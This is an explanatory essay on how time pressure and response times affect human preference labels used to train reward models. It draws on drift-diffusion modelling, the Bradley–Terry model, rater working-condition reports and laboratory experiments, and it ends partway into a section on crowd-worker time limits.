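# Time pressure, response times and human preference labels

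## What are preference labels, and why does the time they take matter?

A preference label records which of two options a person chose as better. Companies that build AI systems collect these labels in bulk. A labeler, who may be a paid contractor or a chatbot user, reads a prompt and an AI system's two responses to it, then picks one. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, on these choices. The reward model scores outputs, and developers use the scores to train the AI system further. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

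The time a labeler takes to pick an option matters for two reasons. First, an employer may impose time pressure, meaning any instruction, limit or incentive that makes a person decide faster than they otherwise would, and hurried people may give worse labels. Second, a researcher may record the response time, which runs from the appearance of the options to the answer. If people decide faster when they think one option is clearly better, response times might add information that the label lacks. Time pressure and response time are easy to confuse, because a labeler who answers in twenty seconds with no time limit produces the same log entry as one who answers in twenty seconds because the task disappears at thirty.

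### From two outputs to a score

People can usually say which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. In *Lecture 8* of a public course on RLHF, Lambert gives this as the basic reason for collecting comparisons, and opens with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. A program can check the answer to a math problem but not whether one poem is better than another, so developers ask people which they prefer.

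The form of the question varies. ChatGPT has shown users two completions side by side. An early version of Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between models, let them declare a tie. In early work on Claude, Anthropic's researchers used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so the labeler had to favor one answer. The content can be demanding in paid work. *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023) describes a contractor who had to compare two answers about the latest news on Florida's ban on gender-affirming care and rate them for helpfulness and relevance.

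The standard way to turn picks into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the log-odds of choosing one option over another equal the difference of their scores. If the outputs A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose the reward model currently gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The formula converts this difference of 1 into a 73% chance that a labeler picks A. Training then penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the labeler's actual choice. If the labeler picked A, the penalty is 0.31 and the scores barely move. If the labeler picked B, the penalty is 1.31 and the scores move much more, toward each other. Over many thousands of pairs, the scores settle where they make the full set of labels most probable. Adding ten to every score would change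 nothing, because the formula uses only the difference between scores.

Developers then fine-tune the AI system to produce outputs that score highly. In 2026 this is no longer the only kind of reward in use, since answers in math and code can be checked automatically. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) accept that human preference data may therefore become less important, but argue in *Position*, a critique of RLHF that comes up again below, that it remains central to safety training, personalization and evaluation. Arena's sales are evidence of its importance for evaluation. The company, which grew out of Chatbot Arena, reached annualized revenue of about $100 million within about eight months of starting to sell comparison tests to businesses, according to Lambert.

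The score is a single number that reflects many things at once. Lambert lists honesty, tone, format and length, along with the labeler's culture and the interface they used, which includes any on-screen clock. If hurrying changes what people notice when they compare two answers, it also changes the score, which training then strongly optimizes the model to raise.

### Direction without strength

A label records that the labeler prefers A to B, but not how much better they think A is, which is called preference strength. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) shows why this matters with the example of an AI system that must choose between a safe action, which always has a mediocre result, and a risky one, which usually turns out well but occasionally ends in catastrophe.

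In an invented example, the catastrophe is worth 0, the good result is worth 100, and the risky action goes wrong one time in ten, so its average value is 90. The system should take the safe action if the labeler values the mediocre result at 95, but the risky one if the labeler values it at 50. Yet a labeler who compares the outcomes two at a time gives the same labels in both cases: good over mediocre, and mediocre over catastrophe. Labels of this kind therefore can't determine which action is right, even if they contain no errors and however many are collected.

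Errors and disagreements in real labels help the Bradley–Terry model estimate how strong a preference is. If 73 out of a hundred people choose A over B, the model fits a gap of about 1 between the scores; if 95 choose A, the gap is about 2.9. This assumes that a split vote reflects weak preferences and not two camps with strong ones. It also requires many labels for the same comparison, and in large RLHF datasets each comparison typically appears once, as Kaufmann and colleagues point out. An infinite gap best fits a single label taken alone, because widening the gap always makes the observed choice more probable. The other comparisons and the limits that developers put on training keep the scores at sensible sizes.

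Knowing how strong a preference is would also help with ordinary comparisons, where no gamble is involved. If someone strongly prefers A to C and only slightly prefers A to B, we can infer that they prefer B to C without asking them.

Developers sometimes ask people directly how strongly they prefer one answer. They did so with the eight-point scale for Claude and in MultiPref, a public dataset in which workers marked each preference as clear or slight and four people judged every pair. But asking adds cost, and people are not very good at reporting their own confidence. Lambert also notes that almost everyone reduces graded answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, which discards the information about strength.

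Response time is attractive because it is easy to record. Kaufmann and colleagues cite earlier work in which faster responses often went with stronger preferences. Psychologists explain this pattern with the drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence adds up until it reaches a threshold. Kaufmann and colleagues also acknowledge that response times are noisy, since some people are slow at everything and some texts take longer to read. A method that trains a reward model on timed choices has to separate the effect of preference strength from these other causes of delay.

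### Clocks in paid rating work

Most public information about time limits in this work concerns people who rate Google's products through contracting firms, and nearly all of it comes from the workers' own accounts.

The shortest limit on record is an exception because it comes from written documents. Alba reported that workers shared these with Bloomberg in 2023, and that they set deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing Bard's answers. Under the same guidelines, raters judging helpfulness did not need to do a rigorous fact check and could rely on what they knew or a quick web search. Three minutes is less unreasonable for that job than for verifying a drug dosage, though medication doses were among the subjects that came up. Google replied that some of the workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating tone or presentation instead.

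Later accounts are similar. *I'm paid $14 an hour to rate AI-generated Google search results* (Allen, 2024), a signed commentary by a rater and union officer, describes a timer of "a few minutes" per result, which Allen considers too short to do the job properly. The widest survey is in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a September 2025 report by the Communications Workers of America that draws on answers from 160 data workers in the United States and 15 interviews. One interviewee, who checks facts on Google projects, had five minutes for each task and compared the job to factory work.

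Sixty-nine percent of respondents to the Communications Workers of America survey had to meet "average estimated times" for their tasks, and more than half of those felt that the times were often too short for accurate work. The survey is good evidence that tight limits exist, but weaker evidence of how common they are for preference labels, because the union campaigns on behalf of these workers and the sample covers many kinds of data work besides comparing two outputs.

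What happens when time runs out differs from job to job, and the differences matter for anyone who wants to study the effect:

- A worker for the contractor Telus said that a rater who spends ten minutes on a five-minute task gets paid for five.
- On some projects at Outlier, a platform for AI training work, a former worker said that a task expired at its maximum time and paid nothing, even after an hour of effort.
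- Salomons (2026), in *digital boss*, a personal blog post from November, recalls tools that timed out and passed the work to someone else.

The second and third of these are strict deadlines, because a late answer does not count. The first only penalizes slowness. More than 60% of the survey's respondents also said that they at least occasionally skip or escalate a task because the allotted time is too short. If people skip the hard comparisons, a time limit changes which comparisons they label as well as how they label them.

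Google denied that an automated system flags workers for exceeding time targets. It also said that its suppliers, as the employers, determine working conditions, including hours and assigned tasks, but Allen writes that Google sets the time limits. The public evidence does not resolve this contradiction. These accounts establish that workers face time pressure, but none of them compares hurried labels with unhurried ones, so experiments are needed to determine how the pressure affects the labels.

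### What could make a label accurate?

*The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reports that GlobalLogic, a firm that supplies raters to Google, expects its content moderators to maintain 97% accuracy. Measuring accuracy requires an answer key. Some tasks have one, or something close to one, but the goldfish poems do not. A former Outlier worker complained to the Communications Workers of America that the projects were subjective, but "they like to say it is objective."

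To ask whether hurry makes labels less accurate, we first have to say what the labels should agree with. There are four usual standards, and the same label can be accurate by one but not by another.

| A label counts as accurate if it agrees with... | Where this can mislead |
|---|---|
| the person's own unhurried ratings | It treats the slow judgment as the true one |
| the same person's choice when they see the pair again | A person can repeat the same mistake, such as always picking the longer answer |
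| an expert's choice | Experts have tastes too, and may know little about what users want |
| the consensus of many labelers | A minority with good reasons counts as wrong |

The first two measures take the individual's own view as the standard and suit matters of taste. The last two suit questions with a factual answer, such as whether a medical answer is safe. A rater who hurries could easily lose accuracy by one measure and keep it by another. For example, someone who falls back on a simple rule under pressure, such as "prefer the answer with more sources," may become more consistent with themselves while agreeing less with the experts. For reward models, accuracy instead means the share of unseen labels that the model predicts correctly, so a reward model can be highly accurate even when the labels are poor.

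### Labels with no settled preference behind them

All four measures rest on the assumption that the labeler already has a preference, which the label records correctly or incorrectly. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt this. They cite survey research going back to the 1960s in which people who were asked the same political question months apart gave answers that were close to random. They also cite psychological work suggesting that people often form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. A label may then reflect the wording or the layout more than anything the person values.

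Their evidence comes from two datasets in which people scored content from 0 to 100. In the first, PRISM, they found 683 pairs of nearly identical items rated by the same person. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of those pairs, about 20%. One person rated a stock greeting in reply to "Hello" at 10, then 50, then 100. In the second, PluriHarms, people judged how harmful a request was. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

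The examples are startling, but the numbers need careful interpretation. Ghafouri and colleagues took 44 of the PRISM inconsistencies, in which prompt and response were exactly the same both times, and classed 57% as "non-attitudes," meaning that the rater had no real view. That figure applies only to cases already selected for inconsistency, not to labels in general. They also report that every inconsistency on generic content, such as greetings, was a non-attitude. This is close to true by construction, because their definition of a non-attitude already depends on whether the content gives anyone a basis for a view. A score out of 100 is also harder to reproduce than a choice between two answers. They acknowledge that comparisons with a clear difference in quality probably do rest on stable preferences.

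In PluriHarms, raters' inconsistency apparently did not average out as noise. The more consistent half of the raters judged content to be more harmful, by 13 points on average, and removing the least consistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the 13-point gap could be a ceiling effect, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to vary. Carelessness is another possible explanation, although the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks. Nobody has yet shown whether removing the inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

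Ghafouri and colleagues mention time pressure only in passing, as something that encourages snap judgments, and did not measure it. But their argument affects how to interpret differences between hurried and unhurried ratings. If a labeler has a settled preference, a deadline can pull the answer away from it, and an unhurried rating is a fair standard for measuring how far. A labeler without one makes up both ratings on the spot, only more slowly when unhurried, so a difference between them gives little reason to believe one over the other.

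## Why does hurrying make choices less accurate?

The usual explanation in psychology is that people who hurry decide on less evidence. Other things equal, faster decisions are less accurate, which is called the speed–accuracy tradeoff. Rafiei and Rahnev (2021), in *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects that cannot be explained by the diffusion model*, note that it also appears in monkeys, rodents and insects. The drift-diffusion model expresses the explanation in formulas, one of which is the Bradley–Terry model in different notation. We can therefore work out how hurrying would affect a reward model, provided that hurrying affects people as the drift-diffusion model assumes.

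### Evidence, drift and barriers

*A Theory of Memory Retrieval* (Ratcliff, 1978) developed the model to explain how people recognize items they have memorized. Suppose someone compares the features of a test word with those of a remembered word. A counter goes up by one for each feature that matches and down by one for each that doesn't. If the count reaches an upper limit, the person judges the words to be the same. If it falls to zero, they judge them to be different. The features come up in a partly random order, so a run of early mismatches can produce a wrong answer. Ratcliff then replaced the separate steps with a continuous process called a diffusion.

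For a labeler choosing between outputs A and B, the model works like this:

1. Part of the response time goes on reading the outputs and, at the end, on pressing a key. This non-decision time has no effect on the choice.
2. The evidence begins at zero. (Any other starting point would favor one output before the labeler had examined either.)
3. The evidence then moves up and down at random around a trend. The slope of the trend is the drift, v, which the model takes to equal the labeler's signed preference strength: positive if they prefer A, negative if they prefer B.
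4. If the evidence reaches a barrier at +a, the labeler picks A. If it reaches −a first, they pick B. The time this takes is the decision time, T.

The noise in step 3 could come from which features of the two answers the labeler happens to notice. This noise explains how someone with a settled preference can still pick the answer they like less.

Suppose the noise has size 1, meaning that its variance grows by 1 per unit of time, and let v be the strength of the preference for the better option. Then

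$$P(\text{better option}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2av}} \qquad\qquad E[T] = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av)$$

where E[T] is the mean decision time and tanh is a function that climbs from 0 toward 1. When v = 0 the choice is a coin flip and the mean decision time is a².

The first formula can be derived by considering an observer who knows that the drift is either +v or −v, with equal chances. When the evidence is at x, the odds in favor of +v are e^(2vx) to 1. Decisions happen only at the barriers, so each one is correct with odds of e^(2av) to 1, which is the first formula. The second formula follows because the noise averages to zero, which makes the average evidence at the moment of decision equal to the drift times the mean decision time. That average is a × P − a × (1 − P), or a·tanh(av), and dividing it by v gives the mean decision time.

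For a preference of strength v = 1, lowering the barrier from 1 to 0.5 reduces mean decision time from 0.76 to 0.23 and accuracy from 88% to 73%. Accuracy here means agreement with the labeler's own preference. The table gives the same calculation for other preference strengths.

| Drift (v) | Accuracy, a = 1 | Accuracy, a = 0.5 | Mean decision time, a = 1 | Mean decision time, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
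| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 62% | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 88% | 73% | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 98% | 88% | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 95% | 0.33 | 0.15 |

Hurrying reduces accuracy most on comparisons of middling difficulty. Choices between near-ties were already close to coin flips, and people still mostly choose correctly when the better option is obvious. Hurrying saves the most time on near-ties, where deliberation was helping least. Extra caution also brings quickly diminishing returns. At v = 1, raising the barrier from 1 to 2 increases accuracy from 88% to 98% but makes the decision take two and a half times as long.

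### What a lower barrier does to a reward model

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024), which applies the drift-diffusion model to systems that learn people's preferences, points out that the model's formula for choices is identical to the Bradley–Terry formula if the score difference r_A − r_B equals 2av. A reward model trained on choices alone therefore learns preference strength multiplied by twice the barrier, rather than preference strength itself.

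The reward model therefore learns a score gap of 2 from the careful labeler with a = 1 and v = 1. From the same labeler at a = 0.5, it learns a gap of 1. Every other gap also halves, even though the labeler's preferences haven't changed.

Collecting more labels reduces the random error but not the shrinkage. With 100 hurried labels on this pair, the estimated gap would be about 1, with a standard error of 0.23. With 10,000 labels, the standard error would drop to 0.02, but the estimate would still be about 1. Hurried labelers therefore can't make up for the shrinkage by producing more labels, even though at a = 0.5 they make more than three decisions in the deliberation time of one careful decision. Their speed advantage is also smaller if reading takes up most of the task, as it probably does with long answers.

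Shrinkage is harmless for some purposes. Halving every gap leaves the ranking of outputs unchanged, and *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* can ignore the factor 2a because its method is only used to find the best option. Shrinkage matters more when developers use the scores to fine-tune an AI system, since they usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original system. Halving the scores has the same effect as doubling that penalty, so the system changes less than intended unless the developers notice and reduce the penalty.

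Mixing barriers within a dataset is a worse problem. Suppose labelers prefer A to B by exactly as much as they prefer B to C, with v = 1 in both cases. If they compare A with B without time pressure and B with C under time pressure, the reward model learns a gap of 2 for the first pair and 1 for the second, and no single scaling factor can correct both. The choice between a safe action and a risky one, described earlier, depends on the ratio between such gaps, so uneven time limits could change which action the AI system takes.

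### Does pressure move only the barrier?

This explanation assumes that time pressure lowers the barrier but does not change the drift. Ratcliff called changes in the barriers "the basis of speed-accuracy trade-off" in his original paper, and the evidence for this assumption is fairly good for simple tasks under moderate pressure.

Palmer, Huk and Shadlen (2005), in *The effect of stimulus strength on the speed and accuracy*, asked observers to judge whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right while aiming for a response time of 0.5, 1 or 2 seconds. The barrier that best fitted their answers rose from about 0.45 at the shortest target to about 1.3 at the longest. Sensitivity, the drift produced by a given strength of motion, changed much less. It was 11% lower at the longest target for one observer and 17% lower for the other. Cutting the target from one second to half a second roughly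 halved the barrier, so the worked example above isn't extreme. Only two people took part, though each made many judgments.

A much larger analysis, *Reexamining the Effects of Speed-Accuracy Instructions with a Diffusion-Model-Based Analysis* (2023), complicates the result. It covers four experiments with more than a million responses and lets every part of the model vary between the speed and accuracy conditions. Under moderate pressure, the barrier and the non-decision time both fell, and any change in drift had little net effect. Under extreme pressure, the drift fell too, and the proposed explanation is that people then take in less of what is in front of them.

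Two experiments come closer to labeling. In *The Drift Diffusion Model can account for the accuracy and reaction time*, Milosavljevic, Malmaud and colleagues (2010) tested preferences directly by having eight students choose between pairs of snacks, either once they were sure or as quickly as possible. The students had to eat one of their choices afterwards. In the fitted model, time pressure affected the height of the barrier and how much the drift varied from one choice to the next. *A drift–diffusion decomposition of conditions that influence shallow (“good enough”) processing* reports a clearer separation with spoken sentences, where instructions to favor speed lowered the barrier and implausible sentences lowered the drift. Practice may also matter. In *Dissociable mechanisms of speed-accuracy tradeoff during visual perceptual learning*, stressing accuracy over speed raised the barrier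 throughout training but raised the drift only at the start, which suggests that hurrying reduces beginners' accuracy more.

For preference labels, losing evidence would be more worrying than lowering the barrier. The better option still gets more than half the votes at a lower barrier, as long as the drift points toward it. But a labeler who stops reading before reaching a wrong drug dosage misses that evidence, and the drift could then point toward the worse answer. Extra labels from people who skimmed in the same way would only make the reward model more confident in the mistake.

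Accuracy alone can't show whether hurrying lowered the barrier or the drift, because the choice formula contains only their product. Halving either one lowers 88% accuracy to 73%. Decision times can separate the two explanations, since weaker evidence makes people slower unless something else changes too. The next table starts from a = 1 and compares a middling pair (v = 1) with an obvious one (v = 3).

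| What pressure changes | Accuracy, middling pair | Accuracy, obvious pair | Mean decision time, middling pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88% | 99.8% | 0.76 |
| Barrier halves | 73% | 95% | 0.23 |
| Drift halves | 73% | 95% | 0.92 |
| Noise doubles | 62% | 82% | 0.24 |
| 39% of answers become coin flips | 73% | 80% | Depends on when people guess |

Guessing is easiest to detect on obvious pairs, because someone who sometimes guesses at random will occasionally get even those wrong. Mixing a few easy pairs into the work would therefore reveal it. Guessing also shrinks the largest gaps between scores the most, while a lower barrier shrinks all gaps by the same proportion.

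Extra noise makes people both faster and less accurate, because the evidence reaches a barrier by chance sooner. *Time to jump*, a conference abstract, describes an experiment in which people distinguished letters from numbers, with a half-second deadline in one condition. Without speed pressure, the noise in most people's evidence was close to the bell curve that the standard model assumes. Under the tightest pressure, the noise had much heavier tails, meaning the evidence sometimes made large, sudden jumps.

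The speed of errors also suggests that time pressure does more than move the barrier. In the simplest version of the model, wrong choices take as long on average as right ones. Rafiei and Rahnev tested this with 20 people who each made 5,000 judgments about the tilt of a faint striped patch, under five levels of speed pressure. They excluded five people who couldn't answer quickly enough at the most extreme level, though including them gave very similar results. Errors were 38 milliseconds faster than correct answers in the "fast" condition but 51 milliseconds slower when there was no pressure. No version of the model in which pressure moved only the barrier could reproduce this pattern. When Rafiei and Rahnev let pressure change every parameter, all of them changed, but the model still didn't fit the data perfectly.

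The score gaps would therefore halve if time pressure mainly changes the barrier, which is a decent approximation for moderate pressure but a poor one for extreme pressure.

### Barriers that fall as time runs out

A person facing a deadline might also lower the barrier as time passes, requiring less evidence to make a choice. A choice made when the barrier has fallen to b has log-odds of 2bv of being correct. If the barrier starts at 1 and drops to 0.25 by the deadline, then at v = 1 the earliest choices are 88% accurate and those made at the deadline are only 62% accurate. Labels in a single dataset, or even from a single labeler, would then be on many different scales.

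Lowering the barrier can be sensible when missing the deadline is worse than giving a wrong answer. *Testing Optimal Timing in Value-Linked Decision Making* (Bhui, 2019) tests a second reason to lower it, which applies even without a deadline. Someone who is still undecided after long deliberation has learned that the options are probably close in value, so it matters less which one they pick and further thought is less useful. A fixed barrier is best only when the person knows in advance how far apart the options are in value but not which one is better.

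Bhui had 23 students watch two groups of dots moving in opposite directions and paid them in proportion to the number of dots moving the way they chose. Models with falling barriers fitted 21 of the 23 students better than models with fixed barriers. Both kinds of model fitted average response times and accuracy well, but fixed barriers predict a long tail of very slow decisions. Falling barriers cut off that tail, which matches the data. Responses were also about one percentage point less accurate for each extra second they took.

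Other researchers doubt that falling barriers are common. Bhui acknowledges that the most comprehensive comparison of published data sets, by Hawkins and colleagues in 2015, mostly favored fixed barriers. In *Of monkeys and men*, Boehm, Hawkins and colleagues (2015) add that most studies claiming that people lower the barrier to maximize their rewards did not vary the rewards. In the Hawkins comparison, falling barriers were more likely after long practice and when rewards for correct answers were delayed. Paid labelers get long practice, but Boehm and colleagues' example of the practice effect comes from nonhuman primates.

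The dispute has lasted partly because other processes can produce similar patterns. If the barrier is fixed but the drift varies between comparisons, slow decisions will tend to be the ones with weak drift, so they will be less accurate, just as if the barrier had fallen. *Bridging Neural and Computational Viewpoints on Perceptual Decision-Making* gives this as one of the main reasons the dominant models have kept fixed barriers. Bhui's analysis left out this variation to keep the models simple, so it doesn't rule out this explanation.

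Evidence that gets stronger or weaker during a decision causes a similar confusion. *Vision for the blind* simulated decisions with fixed barriers and changing evidence, and found that a falling-barrier model fitted the results better unless the non-decision time could vary. Evidence clearly changes as a labeler reads two long answers, so a study of labelers would have to record what they had read by the time they decided. Otherwise, it could easily mistake the effects of reading for impatience.

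Which model fits best may also depend on how long a task takes. According to *Sequential sampling models with variable boundaries and non-normal noise*, Ratcliff often recommended the standard model only for tasks that take less than 1.5 seconds on average, though later work suggests that it may also suit slower ones. *The formation of preference in risky choice* notes that falling barriers seem to do better in tasks longer than two or three seconds. A rater who has three or five minutes to judge an AI system's answer has far longer than people take in most of these experiments. Falling barriers are more plausible for such a rater than for someone making a half-second judgment about dots, but the evidence that they apply to raters is indirect.

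### Judging how much time is left

To use a deadline well, a person has to know roughly when it will arrive. *Caution in decision-making under time pressure is mediated by timing ability* (Miletić and van Maanen, 2019) measured this skill by asking 47 people to press a key twice, 1.5 seconds apart, repeatedly. They then judged which of two circles flashed more often, with a deadline of 1.5 seconds. A correct answer earned a point, a wrong one lost a point, and a missed deadline lost three. People with a more precise sense of time answered more slowly and more accurately, apparently because they could wait longer with less risk of missing the deadline.

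These people also extracted evidence from the flashes more quickly, so they may simply have been better at such tasks. In a second experiment, with 56 people, Miletić and van Maanen adjusted the difficulty for each person and set individual deadlines. Good timers still required more evidence before deciding. But the difference in caution between them and the others was just as large when the deadline was a comfortable five seconds, which would be unexpected if their caution were a response to the short deadline. Models with falling barriers best described 44 of the 56 people, but how far the barrier fell was unrelated to timing ability, contrary to what theories of optimal behavior predict. The result supports a link between timing skill and general caution more firmly than one between timing skill and how people react to a deadline.

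Miletić and van Maanen also checked whether people were guessing as the deadline approached. Adding guesses to the model for the first experiment didn't improve the fit enough to justify the extra complexity. They add that people often seem to lower their standards over time even without a deadline, perhaps because they want to finish. If so, the "unhurried" labels in a comparison also come from people under some time pressure, and the comparison will understate the effect of hurrying.

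### Race models

The main alternatives to the drift-diffusion model are race models. In the version that Miletić and van Maanen used, each option has its own running total, which rises in a straight line toward a shared threshold, and the first total to reach it determines the choice. The starting totals and speeds vary at random between decisions, but there is no moment-to-moment noise. When the threshold is high, a faster total has time to overtake one that started higher. Time pressure lowers the threshold, so random differences in the starting totals decide more of the choices.

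In race models, too, hurry lowers accuracy by reducing the evidence people require before they choose. These models don't generally lead to the Bradley–Terry formula, so lowering this threshold would still shrink the scores, but not necessarily all in the same proportion.

In principle, the two kinds of model make different predictions about pairs of equally good answers. In the drift-diffusion model, only the difference between the options matters, so two excellent answers should take as long to compare as two terrible ones. In a race model, two excellent answers both rise quickly, so the decision comes sooner. Bhui found no effect of overall value on response times but cites earlier studies that did. Such an effect would not rule out every diffusion model. *Time-varying boundaries for diffusion models of decision making and response time* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2014) shows that a diffusion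 model whose barriers can change over time can be made equivalent to a race model. If the barriers can take any shape, researchers may be unable to tell from choices and response times alone which process produced them.

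## How much accuracy do people lose under a time limit?

Some people lose more than twenty percentage points of accuracy when they hurry, and others lose nothing. The length of a time limit is a poor predictor of how much accuracy people lose, because fifteen seconds is plenty for someone who would have answered in ten but far too short for a task that needs two minutes. Researchers have measured the loss for choosing snacks, judging search results and recognizing dog breeds. Nobody appears to have measured it for comparing AI answers, so any estimate for that work has to come from these other tasks.

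### Hurried choices between snacks

The snack experiment by Milosavljevic and colleagues resembles preference labeling in that the only right answer is the person's own taste. At the start of each session, the eight students rated 50 foods from −2 to 2, taking as long as they liked. They then made about 750 choices between foods they had rated differently. A choice counted as accurate if the student picked the food they had rated higher. In the hurried session, the students were told to be quick but had no deadline.

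Mean accuracy fell from 83.2% without time pressure to 75.7% with it, while mean response time fell from 574 to 426 milliseconds. Under the Bradley–Terry model, those accuracies correspond to typical score gaps of 1.60 and 1.14, so a reward model trained on the hurried choices would learn gaps nearly 30% smaller. This conversion is rough because it treats every pair of foods as equally hard.

The average hides large differences between the students:

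- One halved their response time, from 811 to 406 milliseconds, and fell from 97.8% to 80.1%.
- Another fell from 85.7% to 63.5%, the largest loss in the group.
- A third answered only 17 milliseconds faster but still lost 8 points.
- Two students improved. One gained less than a point, but the other went from 66.8% to 80.7%.

With so few people, one unusual student changes the result a lot. Leaving out the one who gained 14 points would raise the average loss from about 7.5 points to 10.7. The accuracy difference has a p-value of 0.09, and a 95% confidence interval calculated from the individual scores runs from a loss of 17 points to a gain of 2. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that hurrying lowers accuracy, but it is too small to show whether the usual loss is 3 points or 15.

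The changes in the fitted drift-diffusion model have the same weakness. Under pressure, the barrier fell by about 40% (p = 0.033), and the drift produced by a given difference in ratings hardly changed. The drift also varied more from one choice to the next (p = 0.09), perhaps because the students had less time to work out how much they wanted each food. But Milosavljevic and colleagues compared seven parameters, so a p-value of 0.033 is weak evidence on its own. Some of the individual fits are also odd. For example, the student who improved by 14 points was fitted with a lower barrier and a weaker, noisier drift under pressure, all of which should have made the choices worse.

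The photographs stayed on the screen for only 20 milliseconds in both sessions, and the students answered by moving their eyes to the left or right. Time pressure therefore reduced their time to think without changing how long they saw the photographs. This matters when applying the result to labelers, because a time limit can reduce both the time they have to read two long answers and the time they have to think about them.

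### Fifteen or thirty seconds to judge a document

Search engineers need people to judge whether documents are relevant to a search topic, often tens of thousands of times. This work involves reading, so it resembles labeling AI answers more than choosing snacks does. It also usually comes with an answer key from more expert judges.

Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016) report in *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments* that time limits improved relevance judgments, with the best quality at 25 to 30 seconds per document. If that held for preference labels, employers could save money and get better data by hurrying people. Maddalena's doctoral thesis, *Crowdsourcing Relevance*, describes the four experiments in full, and the details support a much narrower conclusion.

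In all four experiments, crowd workers in the United States and India rated the relevance of news articles on a four-point scale. The main answer key came from six master's students in information studies. Maddalena measured quality with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when workers agree with the key no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly.

The first experiment had no time limit and collected 3,200 judgments of 40 documents. Half of the judgments took about 13 seconds or less, and three quarters took less than 28 seconds. Majority votes scored 0.50 in the United States and 0.47 in India.

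Maddalena then made each document disappear after a set time, although workers could still answer afterwards or move on early. American workers scored 0.43 with 30 seconds, 0.52 with 15, 0.51 with 7 and 0.39 with 3. Indian workers scored 0.40, 0.43, 0.36 and 0.35 at the same limits. But everyone saw the 30-second documents first, and people in the untimed experiment had done worse on their first two documents, so the 30-second limit was at a disadvantage. The low scores at 3 seconds are more convincing because workers had the most practice by then.

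A third experiment avoided this problem by giving workers the same limit for every document and reusing the documents from the untimed experiment. With 15 seconds, the scores were 0.49 in the United States and 0.50 in India. With 30 seconds, they were 0.47 and 0.48. All four scores are almost the same as the untimed ones.

Maddalena nevertheless concludes that the limit helped, partly because scores rose under a second answer key, from a long-running US program for testing search engines. They went from 0.28 and 0.24 without a limit to 0.38 and 0.35 with 15 seconds. But the untimed figures seem to describe individual workers rather than majority votes, which scored 0.34 and 0.36 by the same key in the untimed experiment. If those are the right figures to compare, the limit made almost no difference here either.

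The strongest apparent benefit came from the last experiment, which worked differently. Each document stayed on the screen for a fixed time, and workers could not move on early. Maddalena also held the total viewing time per document at about 150 seconds, so more workers judged each document when the display time was shorter. The table gives seven of the ten combinations, scored against the main answer key.

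| Time on screen | Workers per document | Agreement, US | Agreement, India |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 s | 25 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| 10 s | 15 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 16.7 s | 9 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| 21.5 s | 7 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 25 s | 6 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 30 s | 5 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 50 s | 3 | 0.48 | 0.49 |

American workers scored 0.61 with a 30-second limit, compared with 0.50 in the untimed experiment. But most untimed judgments had taken far less than 30 seconds, so for most people the limit acted as a minimum and made them spend longer on the document than they would have chosen to. The result could equally well be described as an improvement from slowing people down.

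The peak at 25 to 30 seconds is also uncertain. The American score falls from 0.60 to 0.54 and then rises to 0.61 as the time increases from 21.5 to 30 seconds, which suggests that much of the variation is due to chance. When Maddalena kept the number of workers at three, quality rose with viewing time until about 30 seconds and then leveled off, as in an ordinary speed–accuracy tradeoff.

For the laboratory study in *The Effects of Time Constraints and Document Excerpts on Relevance Assessing Behavior*, Rahbariasl (2018) had 48 people, nearly all of them students, judge the relevance of 120 documents each, with limits of 15, 30 and 60 seconds per document. Half of the documents appeared in full and half as paragraph-long excerpts. Everyone worked under all three limits, in a balanced order so that practice would not favor any one limit. When time ran out, the document disappeared, but the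 participant could still answer. Half of the documents were relevant, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Limit | Mean time used | Accuracy, full documents | Accuracy, excerpts | Answers given after the document vanished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 s | 9.0 s | 69% | 72% | 18% |
| 30 s | 12.3 s | 70% | 71% | 7% |
| 60 s | 17.0 s | 72% | 73% | 2% |

Cutting the limit from 60 to 15 seconds nearly halved the time people used and lowered their accuracy by about two points, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). The study had no untimed condition, but participants rarely hit the 60-second limit, so that condition was probably close to untimed.

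A small real loss of accuracy seems more likely than none, even though the result was not significant. Rahbariasl also measured how well people could tell relevant documents from irrelevant ones, separately from any general tendency to answer "relevant." This measure fell from 1.29 to 1.12 (p = 0.08), and from 1.27 to 1.01 for full documents. The kind of errors people made also changed, as they wrongly accepted 30% of irrelevant documents under the tightest limit, up from 23%.

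*Time-Limits and Summaries for Faster Relevance Assessing* (2019), the published version of this research, covers 60 participants and reaches the same conclusion about accuracy. It also reports that good summaries save as much time as a tight limit and are more pleasant to work with. An employer who wants faster labels might therefore do better to shorten the material than to tighten the time limit. That is harder with AI answers, because a summary could leave out the mistake a labeler should catch.

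### A tenth of a second to recognize a dog

Lim, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*, studied time limits as a way to make crowd workers' hourly pay more predictable. Many of these workers get a flat fee based on how long a task should take, so slow workers end up with a low hourly wage. A fixed viewing time would reduce that problem, but it would only be useful if it didn't ruin the labels.

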